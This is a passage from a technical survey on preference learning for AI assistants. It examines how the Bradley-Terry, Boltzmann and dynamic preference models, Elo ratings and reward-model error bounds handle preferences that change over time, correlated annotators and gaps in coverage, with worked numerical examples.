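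PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, barely learned to help, apparently because the rewards were too noisy for it to learn prediction and action together. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates the two. A neural network predicts the block at each location and the person's next action, and a search uses these predictions to plan. In simulation, a model of a human builder needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about 26 percent of the house. Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human one and 4.0 for an expert human.

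The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke one block, and it removed the other extra blocks. Removing them makes sense if the person always wanted lower walls, but less so if they have just decided to add a window. The human study couldn't test a change of mind, since each participant built the same house five times in a row, including a practice round. The search procedure doesn't seem to require a fixed house, so training on plans that change partway through would be a natural next experiment.

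### Recent work with changing goals

The fixed parameter is still common in new work. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, draws θ together with the starting state, as the 2016 definition did. In robotics, however, several systems let the goal change during a task:

- *Dreaming to Assist* (2024) mainly studies simulated racing drivers who try either to pass or to stay behind for a whole episode. In extra tests, the researchers switched the driver's intention partway through. Their assistant helped struggling drivers more than a baseline did, although the baseline worked well with skilled ones.
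- *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that guides a pedestrian whose destination it doesn't know. It steers towards junctions where the person's choice will be informative, and treats an unexpected turn as a change of destination.
- *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) gives the goal a time index, θₜ, for a person steering a robot arm. The robot can infer the goal only if it is on the current list of candidates, so the method also has to keep that list up to date.

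In all three, the robot tries to follow the person's goal, and its actions aren't meant to change that goal. The pedestrian guide influences where the person walks, but only to learn where they want to go.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee for changing preferences. In each round, the human sees the current θₜ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. The preferences can follow any sequence fixed before play begins. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one for how the human signals each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each signal. Over T rounds, their algorithms get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the benchmark's total reward, minus a term that grows no faster than about T^(3/4). If the players agree on a code beforehand, this term grows no faster than about √T. Under a standard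 assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

This works without a fixed θ because the benchmark requires only a fixed code for what Alice's gestures mean. She may want a salad on Monday and a burger on Tuesday, as long as the same gesture can mean "salad" every time. The assistant doesn't have to remember what she wanted last week, because she signals what she wants now.

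The guarantee fails if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved. Suppose there are ten possible preferences, the human has only nine signals, and the players succeed when the assistant identifies the current preference. The best fixed pair would succeed in at least 90 percent of rounds, since it could use a separate signal for each preference except the rarest. Under the guarantee, the players would succeed in at least about 57 percent of rounds, minus a term that becomes negligible over time. But the researchers prove that the adversary can always pick a preference that the players have at most a 50 percent chance of identifying. This is a worst case, because the adversary chooses preferences to make the players fail, whereas a persuasive assistant would shift the human's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The proof therefore leaves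 open whether a guarantee is possible when the assistant's influence is weaker or more predictable.

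## Constant scores in Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann preference models

An assistance game can represent a changing preference by letting θ change within the hidden state. The Bradley-Terry model has no hidden state and gives each option i a single score sᵢ. The log-odds that i beats j are sᵢ − sⱼ, no matter when someone makes the comparison.

Every repetition of a comparison therefore has the same odds. If A beats B with probability 0.88 in January, it must also do so in June. The odds for different pairs also constrain each other, because (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) = s_A − s_C. If A beats B with probability 0.88 and B beats C with probability 0.73, the log-odds are about 2 and 1, so A must beat C with log-odds of about 3, or probability 0.95. Ten options form 45 pairs, but nine score differences determine the odds for all of them.

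Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many derivations of the formula. One starts from the requirement that odds multiply in this way. This is equivalent to a "product rule", under which the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. Another starts from the requirement that each option's total number of wins contains everything the results can reveal about the scores. The log-likelihood shows why the model has this property:

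Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ mᵢⱼ log(exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

Here wᵢ is the number of times option i won, mᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. The dates of the wins do not appear in the formula.

Researchers can seldom check whether repeated comparisons have the same odds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed for this check. PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, contains some repeats. Of 44 cases in which an annotator rated identical content inconsistently, the paper classifies 14 as preferences constructed during the task and only one as instability in a genuine preference.

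In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Constant scores predict this pattern. If a person's scores for two options differ by 2, the person makes the same choice twice with probability 0.79, but if they differ by 0.2, the probability is only 0.505, barely better than chance.

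### Assumptions that can fail while preferences stay constant

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes transitivity, a logistic curve and a single noise level. Each of these can fail even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose three friends vote on dinner. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce these results, even though they are the same every evening.

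The logistic curve matters less than the assumption of constant scores. The Thurstone-Mosteller model also uses constant scores but replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.88 each, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C with probability 0.98, and Thurstone-Mosteller predicts 0.99. Hamilton and colleagues say the two models usually fit data about equally well.

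The coefficient β sets the noise level in the Boltzmann model. If fatigue halves an annotator's β, the probability of picking A over B falls from 0.88 to 0.73, although the reward difference is still 2. But as long as β is positive, the better option always has a probability above one half, so fatigue alone cannot explain a clear reversal like Alice's between January and June.

### One reward function for every label

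Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. Their model adds up an estimated reward r̂ over the steps of each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ r̂(clip 1) − Σ r̂(clip 2)))).

Training fits r̂ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons collected so far. Each database entry holds two clips and a label, but no date. Training assumes a fixed reward because it fits the same r̂ to every entry.

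Christiano and colleagues warn that r̂ may be "non-stationary" because the estimate changes as new labels arrive during training, and they chose reinforcement learning algorithms that can handle this. But the human reward that r̂ is supposed to approximate has no time index. Suppose someone favours A over B with probability 0.88 for 600 comparisons, then with probability 0.12 for the next 100. The fitted model would still favour A, with probability 0.77.

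"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so no predicted probability can exceed 0.95. This modifies the logistic curve but leaves the reward constant. A constant reward was a reasonable approximation in the paper's experiments because contractors had a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the feedback for a task took between 30 minutes and five hours. The assumption is harder to justify when collecting labels for a commercial assistant over many months.

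Jeon and colleagues extend the assumption to many other kinds of feedback, including corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. In their "reward-rational choice" framework, each piece of feedback is a choice cᵢ from a set of options, and a "grounding" function ψᵢ translates each option into robot behaviour. Pressing the off switch, for example, translates into the robot staying where it is for the rest of the task. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function r, their joint probability is

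P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = ∏ [exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(c)))],

where the sum runs over the options available for the i-th piece. The options, the grounding and the noise level can all differ from one piece of feedback to the next. Only r has no subscript.

Some of this feedback may be old. One of their examples is a robot that finds an untrodden carpet and infers that people have avoided walking on it. Suppose the owner also once steered the robot away from the carpet but now tells it to take the short way across. Suppose too that each signal is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under the preference it supports as under the opposite one. With equal prior probabilities, the two older signals outweigh the instruction, and the robot is 88 percent confident that it should avoid the carpet. If the owner stopped caring about the carpet last week, only the instruction is relevant, and the probability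 should be 12 percent.

A designer could discount the old signals by giving them a smaller β. In a two-option version of this example, cutting their β to a quarter would lower the robot's confidence to 27 percent. But the model would then represent the owner as careless in the past, when they were reliable and later changed their mind.

Mixing kinds of feedback can also hide a change in a person's preferences. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments on choosing which feedback to request, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons became more useful later. If the person's preferences changed in between, the demonstrations and comparisons would conflict, and a designer could easily attribute the conflict to the difference in feedback type.

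### Three months of comparisons

Suppose an annotator makes 100 comparisons a month. They prefer A to B 88 times in the first month, B to C 88 times in the second, and C to A 88 times in the third. A Bradley-Terry model fits each month's data perfectly, with a score difference of about 2 between the two options.

Now suppose a developer pools all 300 labels. A has 88 wins against B and 12 against C, for a total of 100. B and C also have 100 wins each. Since every pair appears equally often and only the win totals matter, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50 percent for every comparison. Its average log loss, which is the negative log-probability of a label, is log 2 ≈ 0.69. For the monthly models it is

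−0.88 log(0.88) − 0.12 log(0.12) ≈ 0.37.

The monthly models need three score differences instead of two, but they make the 300 labels more than 10⁴² times as likely.

The pooled model makes the same predictions for this annotator as for one with β = 0, who chooses at random. The developer might therefore discard this annotator's labels as noise, even though the annotator was 88 percent reliable in every month.

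It is also possible that the annotator never changed and simply has cyclic preferences, like the three friends. Three constant probabilities, one for each pair, fit these labels exactly as well as the monthly models. The data cannot separate the two explanations because each pair appears in only one month. Repeating a comparison would separate them. Suppose the annotator's scores for A, B and C are (2, 0, 1) in month one, (1, 2, 0) in month two and (0, 1, 2) in month three, which fits all the labels above. The probability that A beats B would then be:

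| Model | Month one | Month two | Month three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing scores | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Constant cyclic preferences | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry fit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without such checks, unstable labels can go unnoticed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, and that training reward models on unstable labels of this kind did not visibly change the standard evaluation metrics.

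### Scores that vary over time

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model gives each score a time index, so the log-odds that i beats j at time t are sᵢ(t) − sⱼ(t). Statisticians developed it largely for sport. Cattelan, Varin and Firth (2013), in *Dynamic Bradley–Terry modelling of sports tournaments*, point out that injuries, tiredness and team psychology can change a team's ability during a season. They model ability as a weighted average of past results:

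new ability = λ · b · (last result) + (1 − λ) · (old ability).

In basketball, the last result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The parameter b converts results into ability, and λ sets how quickly older results lose weight. If λ is 0.1, the last match has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. The model uses separate abilities for home and away matches.

The researchers fitted two models to the 1,230 games of the 2009–2010 NBA season, one with constant team abilities and one with changing abilities. Both ranked Cleveland first and New Jersey last, but they swapped the Lakers and Orlando in second and third place. Constant scores can therefore be good enough for ranking teams over a whole season, even if the teams' abilities vary from week to week.

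In this model, if b is positive, a win directly raises the team's ability for its next match. The equivalent for preferences would be a person who likes an option more because they chose it last time, so their labels would not be independent.

Other versions let the scores follow any sufficiently smooth curve that does not depend on the comparison results. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates the scores at time t by giving each comparison a weight that shrinks with its distance from t, then fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted results. A bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights shrink. The weighting lets the estimate use information from nearby dates, which helps because the data from a single date may not connect all the options. In the three-month example, month one contains no information about C.

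Their guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the win probabilities can change, rather than constant scores. It also requires comparisons of every pair throughout the period. With N options and T comparisons per pair, evenly spread among the pairs, the error at a given time is at most of order (log N / (NT))^(1/3), with high probability. For constant scores, the exponent is 1/2. Halving the error bound therefore takes about eight times as many comparisons per pair, compared with four times as many for constant scores.

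Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, assume smoother scores, with three continuous derivatives, and independent outcomes. They prove that, with probability approaching 1 as the data grow, the relative error at time t is at most

C₁ · √(1/(nMh)) + C₂ · h²,

where n is the number of options, M is the smallest number of comparisons for any pair, and the whole period has length 1. The first term comes from random variation in the labels, and the second from changes in the scores within the window. If both constants are 1 and nM is 100,000, the terms are:

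| Bandwidth h | Error from random labels | Error from changing scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.0001 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Setting the two terms equal gives h = (nM)^(−1/5), and the error is then of order (nM)^(−2/5).

The smoothness assumption rules out sudden changes in preference. If a person's probability of choosing A jumps from 0.88 to 0.12, a symmetric window centred on the jump gives an estimate of 0.5, however many comparisons it contains. The three-month example also violates the requirement to compare every pair throughout. A narrow window contains only one pair, while a window wide enough to contain all three recreates the pooled model.

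RLHF raises two further problems. First, teams play each other repeatedly, but a language model's responses are mostly new, so researchers would have to let a reward model's weights drift instead of tracking a score for each response. Second, both guarantees apply to times within the period of data collection, but developers need to know what people will want afterwards. NS-DPO, Son and colleagues' method of giving older labels less weight, addresses the first problem. It estimates preferences at the end of that period, but not beyond it.

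### Chess ratings and chatbot rankings

The Elo system used in chess changes a player's rating after each game by K · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability predicted from the ratings, and K is the largest possible change. Elo makes predictions with the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, as *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) explains, but updates its scores as results arrive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each update as one noisy step towards a higher likelihood. A larger K makes the ratings adapt faster but fluctuate more, as does a larger constant step size in the earlier running estimate of Alice's choices.

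If Elo processed the three months of labels in order, with K = 32 and equal starting ratings, A would end roughly 350 points below C and 300 below B. The ratings would predict that B beats A about 85 percent of the time, although A won 88 percent of their comparisons. A's defeats by C in month three lowered its rating, and therefore its predicted chances against B. This prediction may be right, but the labels do not test it.

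Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, moved in the opposite direction. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch from Elo to a Bradley-Terry fit of all the votes, which gave more stable ratings. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how human and AI judges evaluate models in Indian languages, gives the usual justification, which is that a language model's weights do not change without further training, so the order of its contests should not matter.

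However, fixed weights keep only the competitors constant. The voters on a chatbot leaderboard, their questions or their tastes may still change, whereas in chess the rules for winning stay the same even as the players change. Similarly, the person judging a reward model's stored responses may change, even though the responses don't.

### How well people fit the assumed model

Even with a constant reward, people may judge a clip by something other than its total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare Christiano and colleagues' formula, which uses the sum of rewards within a clip (the partial return), with one based on regret. For tasks without randomness,

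regret = value of the starting state − (partial return + value of the final state),

where a state's value is the best return still available from it. A clip's regret is therefore the return that its actions gave up.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and starts four steps from its destination. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the standard formula predicts a 50-50 choice. If we leave out the reward for arriving, which is the same in both cases, the regrets are −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip with probability 0.98.

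The researchers taught people the rewards of a delivery game, expressed in dollars, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average log loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Regret fits better but still leaves much of the variation in people's choices unexplained. A researcher who used partial return could mistake some consistent choices for noise or a change in reward.

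Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (April 2026 version), tried to bring people's choices closer to a chosen model. They used the same type of game and randomly assigned participants to different conditions:

- Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices significantly towards the corresponding model. These groups had 39 and 43 participants, compared with 42 in the control group.
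- Training people to use either measure also worked, with 10 participants per group. When the researchers then tested participants on a different game, only the training in partial return had a significant effect.
- Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect in the standard game. These groups had nine participants each.

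The interventions changed people's choices without changing the rewards they had learned. If a company reworded its labelling question between January and June, a reward model could therefore show a change in preferences that never happened. The difference between partial return and regret is less likely to matter when people compare single chatbot responses, because the two models largely coincide for one-step decisions. Wording could still affect what people pay attention to.

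These studies cannot show whether people's own rewards stay constant, because the researchers supplied a reward function and held it fixed. Researchers could use the same game to test how well a method detects change by altering the payoffs halfway through without marking the change in the learning algorithm's input.

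## Independent, identically distributed comparisons and reward-model guarantees

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so its guarantees need more than constant scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this task with ranking chatbots. It describes a leaderboard with more than 1.7 million votes on 130 language models, whereas a response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison. Estimating a separate score for each of N options takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 20,000 responses that is roughly 200,000 comparisons, but using each response once gives only 10,000. The reward model therefore has to use what the responses have in common.

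Zhu and colleagues, whose bound appeared in the first section, study the simplest model that does this. The reward of response a to prompt s is θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a vector of d known features, which could be the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. Prompts come from a fixed distribution ρ, and the two responses from a distribution that depends only on the prompt. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with parameter θ\*.

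Let xᵢ be the first response's features minus the second's in comparison i, and let M = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The theorem measures an error Δ = θ̂ − θ\* by ‖Δ‖_M = √(ΔᵀMΔ). This is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences for the pairs in the dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_(M+λI) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

Here B is the maximum length of θ\*, and λ is a small number that can be zero if the comparisons cover every direction. γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. If score differences never exceed 2, γ is about 0.105. If they can reach 10, γ is about 0.000045. The main part of the bound is then about 2,300 times larger, because a comparison provides little information when its result is nearly certain.

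### When a good estimate gives a bad policy

The first section mentioned a case with four actions in which this bound holds but the resulting policy is poor. In that case θ\* is (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the four responses are:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 against a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 against a₁, one against a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one against a₂ |
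| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Only the comparison between a₂ and a₃ provides direct evidence about the first weight. The worse response, a₂, wins that comparison with probability 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27. When a₂ wins and n is large, the estimated first weight is positive, so a policy that picks the highest estimated reward chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. The extra comparisons are all between a₁ and a₂, so the average loss stays near 0.27 however large n becomes.

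Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. Their algorithm considers every θ within the error bound of θ̂ and judges each policy by the θ that makes it look worst. For a single response this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward:

θ̂ · φ − (error bound) · √(φᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹φ).

For a₁, the square root grows like √n and cancels the shrinking error bound, so the penalty never disappears. For a₄, the square root is close to 1, even though a₄ never appeared in a comparison. Its features equal those of a₁ minus those of a₂, so the many comparisons between two bad responses show how good a₄ is.

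The guarantee for the pessimistic policy multiplies the error bound by a coverage term,

√(uᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹u),

where u is the best policy's average feature vector over prompts from ρ, minus any fixed reference vector. Subtracting a reference vector is harmless because it changes every policy's value equally. If the coverage term stays bounded, the lost reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The data must be informative about what the best policy does, but not about every possible response. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given limit on coverage, no method can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimate improved with more data but the ordinary policy did not, while the pessimistic policy did.

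Such a region is hard to calculate for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty plays a similar role in practice, since it keeps the policy close to responses like those in the data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, value-incentivized preference optimization. When no new labels are available, this method adds a penalty to the fit for reward functions that imply a large improvement over a chosen baseline policy. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, it therefore favours those that imply a smaller improvement.

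Gaps in coverage also affect DPO, which has no separate reward model. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) assume a fixed prompt distribution and a single true reward, and prove that the DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the data. Suppose the data contain only comparisons between responses A and B. A policy with probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C has the same loss as one with 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, because A is twice as likely as B in both. The second policy usually gives C, even though no one has compared C with another response.

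*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests how much coverage matters on real datasets. The researchers trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and evaluated them on the same general-purpose test set. A measure of how well the training comparisons connected to the test comparisons helped explain performance beyond what the size of the reward differences explained. Two of the datasets focus on safety, so they match general instructions poorly.

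### Where the proof uses each premise

The proof of the error bound compares the loss at θ̂ with the loss at θ\*. Let pᵢ be the probability under θ\* that the first response wins comparison i, and let the residual vᵢ be the label (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus pᵢ. If pᵢ is 0.88, the residual is 0.12 after a win and −0.88 after a loss. The loss ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood, and its gradient at θ\* is

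∇ℓ(θ\*) = −(1/n) Σ vᵢxᵢ.

Each residual has mean zero, since 0.88 × 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.88 = 0. This step requires every label to come from the same θ\*, so it uses conditions 1 to 3 from the earlier list: θ is constant over time, shared by everyone and unaffected by the policy.

The residuals must also cancel out in a finite dataset. Because the labels are independent (condition 4) and each residual is at most 1 in absolute value, a standard concentration inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gradient's squared length, measured using (M + λI)⁻¹, is at most C₁ · (d + log(1/δ)) / n. This step also treats the list of questions as given, which is legitimate if earlier answers did not influence it.

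Finally, the loss has to curve upwards around θ\*, or a very wrong θ could fit almost as well as the right one. The second derivative of the loss at θ is (1/n) Σ p(1 − p)xᵢxᵢᵀ, with p evaluated at the same θ. This is at least γM, so the loss curves upwards in every direction the questions cover.

The three steps combine easily if λ is zero. Because θ̂ minimizes the loss, ℓ(θ̂) is no greater than ℓ(θ\*). The curvature then gives

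(γ/2) · ‖Δ‖²_M ≤ −∇ℓ(θ\*) · Δ ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ\*)‖ · ‖Δ‖_M,

and dividing by ‖Δ‖_M shows that the error is at most 2/γ times the length of the gradient.

The error bound holds even if the questions are not identically distributed. A researcher could write all the prompts in advance, with easy ones first and hard ones last, and the proof would still work. The fixed distribution ρ matters for the policy guarantee, which averages the lost reward over prompts from ρ. If users send different prompts after deployment, researchers have to recalculate the coverage term for those prompts.

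### Questions chosen from earlier answers

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a researcher who can choose the questions should ask about the pair whose feature difference the data cover worst. In the example with four responses, the researcher would next compare a₁ with a₃ or a₂ with a₄, and either comparison would add new evidence about the first weight. This rule uses only the earlier questions. If the choice also depends on the earlier answers, the concentration step no longer holds as written.

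A martingale argument works even when the choice of each question depends on earlier answers. The next residual still averages zero given all the earlier questions and answers and the question just asked. The running total of vᵢxᵢ is therefore a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games but sets each stake after seeing the previous results. For two comparisons i < j, the average of (vᵢxᵢ) · (vⱼxⱼ) is zero, because vⱼ averages zero given the earlier comparisons and xⱼ. The cross terms in the variance therefore vanish, as they do for independent labels.

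Concentration inequalities for martingales then give nearly the same error bound when questions are chosen adaptively. The usual version replaces d with a term of order d log n, which loosens the bound by a logarithmic factor, but adaptive questions can greatly improve coverage.

The argument preserves the zero average of the total residual, as the earlier example of Alice choosing between two dishes shows. She picks A or B with probability 1/2 each, and the researcher repeats the question only if she picks B. A's average share of wins is 0.625 instead of 0.5. But the total residual is 0.5 with probability 1/2 (A), 0 with probability 1/4 (B, then A) and −1 with probability 1/4 (B twice), which averages to zero. The bias appears only when the researcher divides by the number of questions, which depends on the answers. The martingale bound allows for such a bias but limits its size.

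Chen and colleagues warn, however, that adaptive data collection often invalidates inference methods designed for independent data, including ordinary confidence intervals. The martingale argument also still depends on condition 4, because if seeing one pair of answers changes how a person judges the next pair, the next residual may no longer average zero.

### Ten thousand labels from a hundred annotators

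Suppose 100 annotators each label 100 comparisons between the same two kinds of response, and the residuals of any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05. Labels from different annotators are independent. If each residual has variance σ², the variance of the average of n residuals is

(σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1) · c),

where m is the number of labels per annotator and c is the correlation. The factor in brackets is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 10,000 labels are therefore worth about 10,000 / 5.95 ≈ 1,700 independent ones, and typical errors are about 2.4 times as large as they would be with independent labels.

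Even mild disagreement among annotators can produce a correlation of 0.05. This happens, for example, if half of the annotators prefer the first kind of response with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.81. Strictly speaking, condition 2 then fails as well, but the average residual still tends to zero as the number of annotators grows, provided the target is the population's average preference.

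It helps much more to add annotators than to add labels from the same people:

| Annotators | Labels from each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,681 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,963 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 6,897 |

With 100 annotators, the effective number of comparisons cannot exceed 100 / 0.05 = 2,000. In a model with many features, the loss of information can also differ between weights. If annotators disagree only about length, their shared residuals mainly affect the estimated weight for length.

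### How InstructGPT handled rankings

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Because these pairs were correlated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as a single element of a training batch stopped the overfitting. It also took less computation, since the model processed each response only once.

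The pairs in a ranking are dependent. If three equally good responses were compared in pairs with independent labels, the results would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but a ranking never contains a cycle. Zhu and colleagues show that the error bound still holds if n counts prompts instead of pairs. They assume that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, in which the top response is chosen by the Boltzmann rule, then the next from those remaining, and so on. The order of any two responses in such a ranking follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so each pair's residual still averages zero. The proof then needs independence only between prompts.

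Splitting rankings into pairs loses some information. With enough prompts, maximizing the likelihood of whole rankings gives more accurate estimates than splitting them. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, this advantage was larger with nine responses per prompt than with four.

If labelers had ranked nine responses for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts, they would have produced almost 1.2 million pairs but only 33,000 rankings. Even the rankings would not be independent if labelers had consistent tastes. If 40 people had shared the work equally, and rankings by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of independent rankings would be about 780 by the formula above. This figure is only illustrative, because it treats the rankings as repeated measurements of a single quantity.

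### A reward that changes during data collection

Correlation slows learning, but a changing θ can make the estimate converge to the wrong value. Suppose θᵢ is the parameter when a person gives label i, and the developer wants the parameter at the end of data collection, θ_T. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the residual relative to θ_T splits into two parts:

yᵢ − σ(θ_T · xᵢ) = [yᵢ − σ(θᵢ · xᵢ)] + [σ(θᵢ · xᵢ) − σ(θ_T · xᵢ)].

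The first part averages zero and cancels out over many labels, as before. The second part is not random at all once the questions and the path of θ are given, and it cancels out only by luck. If the changes are small, it is approximately wᵢ · xᵢᵀ(θᵢ − θ_T), where wᵢ is the slope of σ at θ_T · xᵢ. Putting this into the gradient and dividing by the curvature gives the bias:

θ̂ − θ_T ≈ (Σ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ(θᵢ − θ_T) + random error.

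The bias is a weighted average of the distances between past parameters and the present one. The number of labels cancels out, but the bias depends on when people answered each kind of question. If a company asked about length only in January and about tone only in June, the model would combine people's January preferences about length with their June preferences about tone.

Suppose Alice's score for refusing fast food, minus her score for ordering it, falls steadily from 2 to 0 while she labels the same comparison at regular intervals. Her average probability of choosing refusal is about 0.72, so the estimated difference approaches log(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.93. The random error is about 0.2 with 100 labels, 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million. By the end she is indifferent, but a model fitted to a million labels would imply, with near certainty, that she favours refusing.

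Pessimism does not help here, because its guarantee requires the true parameter to lie within the error bound of the estimate. As data accumulate, that region shrinks around 0.93 and excludes 0. Using only the latest 1,000 of the 10,000 labels would reduce the bias to about 0.1 but raise the random error to about 0.06.

Son and colleagues also separate "learning" error from "tracking" error, and prove a bound for their method of discounting old labels. They assume enough labels at every time step and a known variation budget B_T, which is an upper limit on the total distance θ moves over T steps. With a suitable discount rate, the lost reward is at most of order d · √B_T · n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms. If B_T is fixed, halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many when θ is constant. If preferences keep drifting at the same speed, however, B_T and the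 number of labels both grow in proportion to the length of data collection, so the bound gets larger over time.

The experiments simulated drift by changing the source of the labels. In one, the preferences shifted from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. A Llama 2 model trained with discounting predicted the final preferences more than 60 percent of the time, compared with around 55 percent for methods that treated all labels alike. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference in this experiment. In another, one reward model supplied the early labels and another supplied the rest, and discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most of the comparisons. When the labels did not drift, discounting matched ordinary DPO. These results show that the method can handle known, artificial changes,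 but the experiments did not measure how often human labels change this much.

### Neural reward models

Most reward models are neural networks whose weights are all trained, so their rewards are not linear in fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward function can curve. This term does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

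Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted preference probabilities can converge to the true ones. They use a fixed embedding with d dimensions and measure error by a capped version of KL divergence. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks like n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons and k is larger when the true probabilities are smoother and more regular. If k is 2 and d is 8, halving the bound takes 32 times as many comparisons. If k is 2 and d is 4,096, the exponent is about −0.0005, so the theorem is no practical guide to how many labels a developer needs.

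More recent results improve on different parts of this:

- *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the regret of deep reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, with sharper bounds when the comparisons are of high quality.
- *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) bounds the final policy's lost reward directly, without first bounding the error in θ. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the bound does not depend on the number of features, but the result requires a linear reward and good feature coverage.

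Chen and colleagues' book, dated November 2026, still presents reward modelling with one true reward function and a dataset of independent samples.

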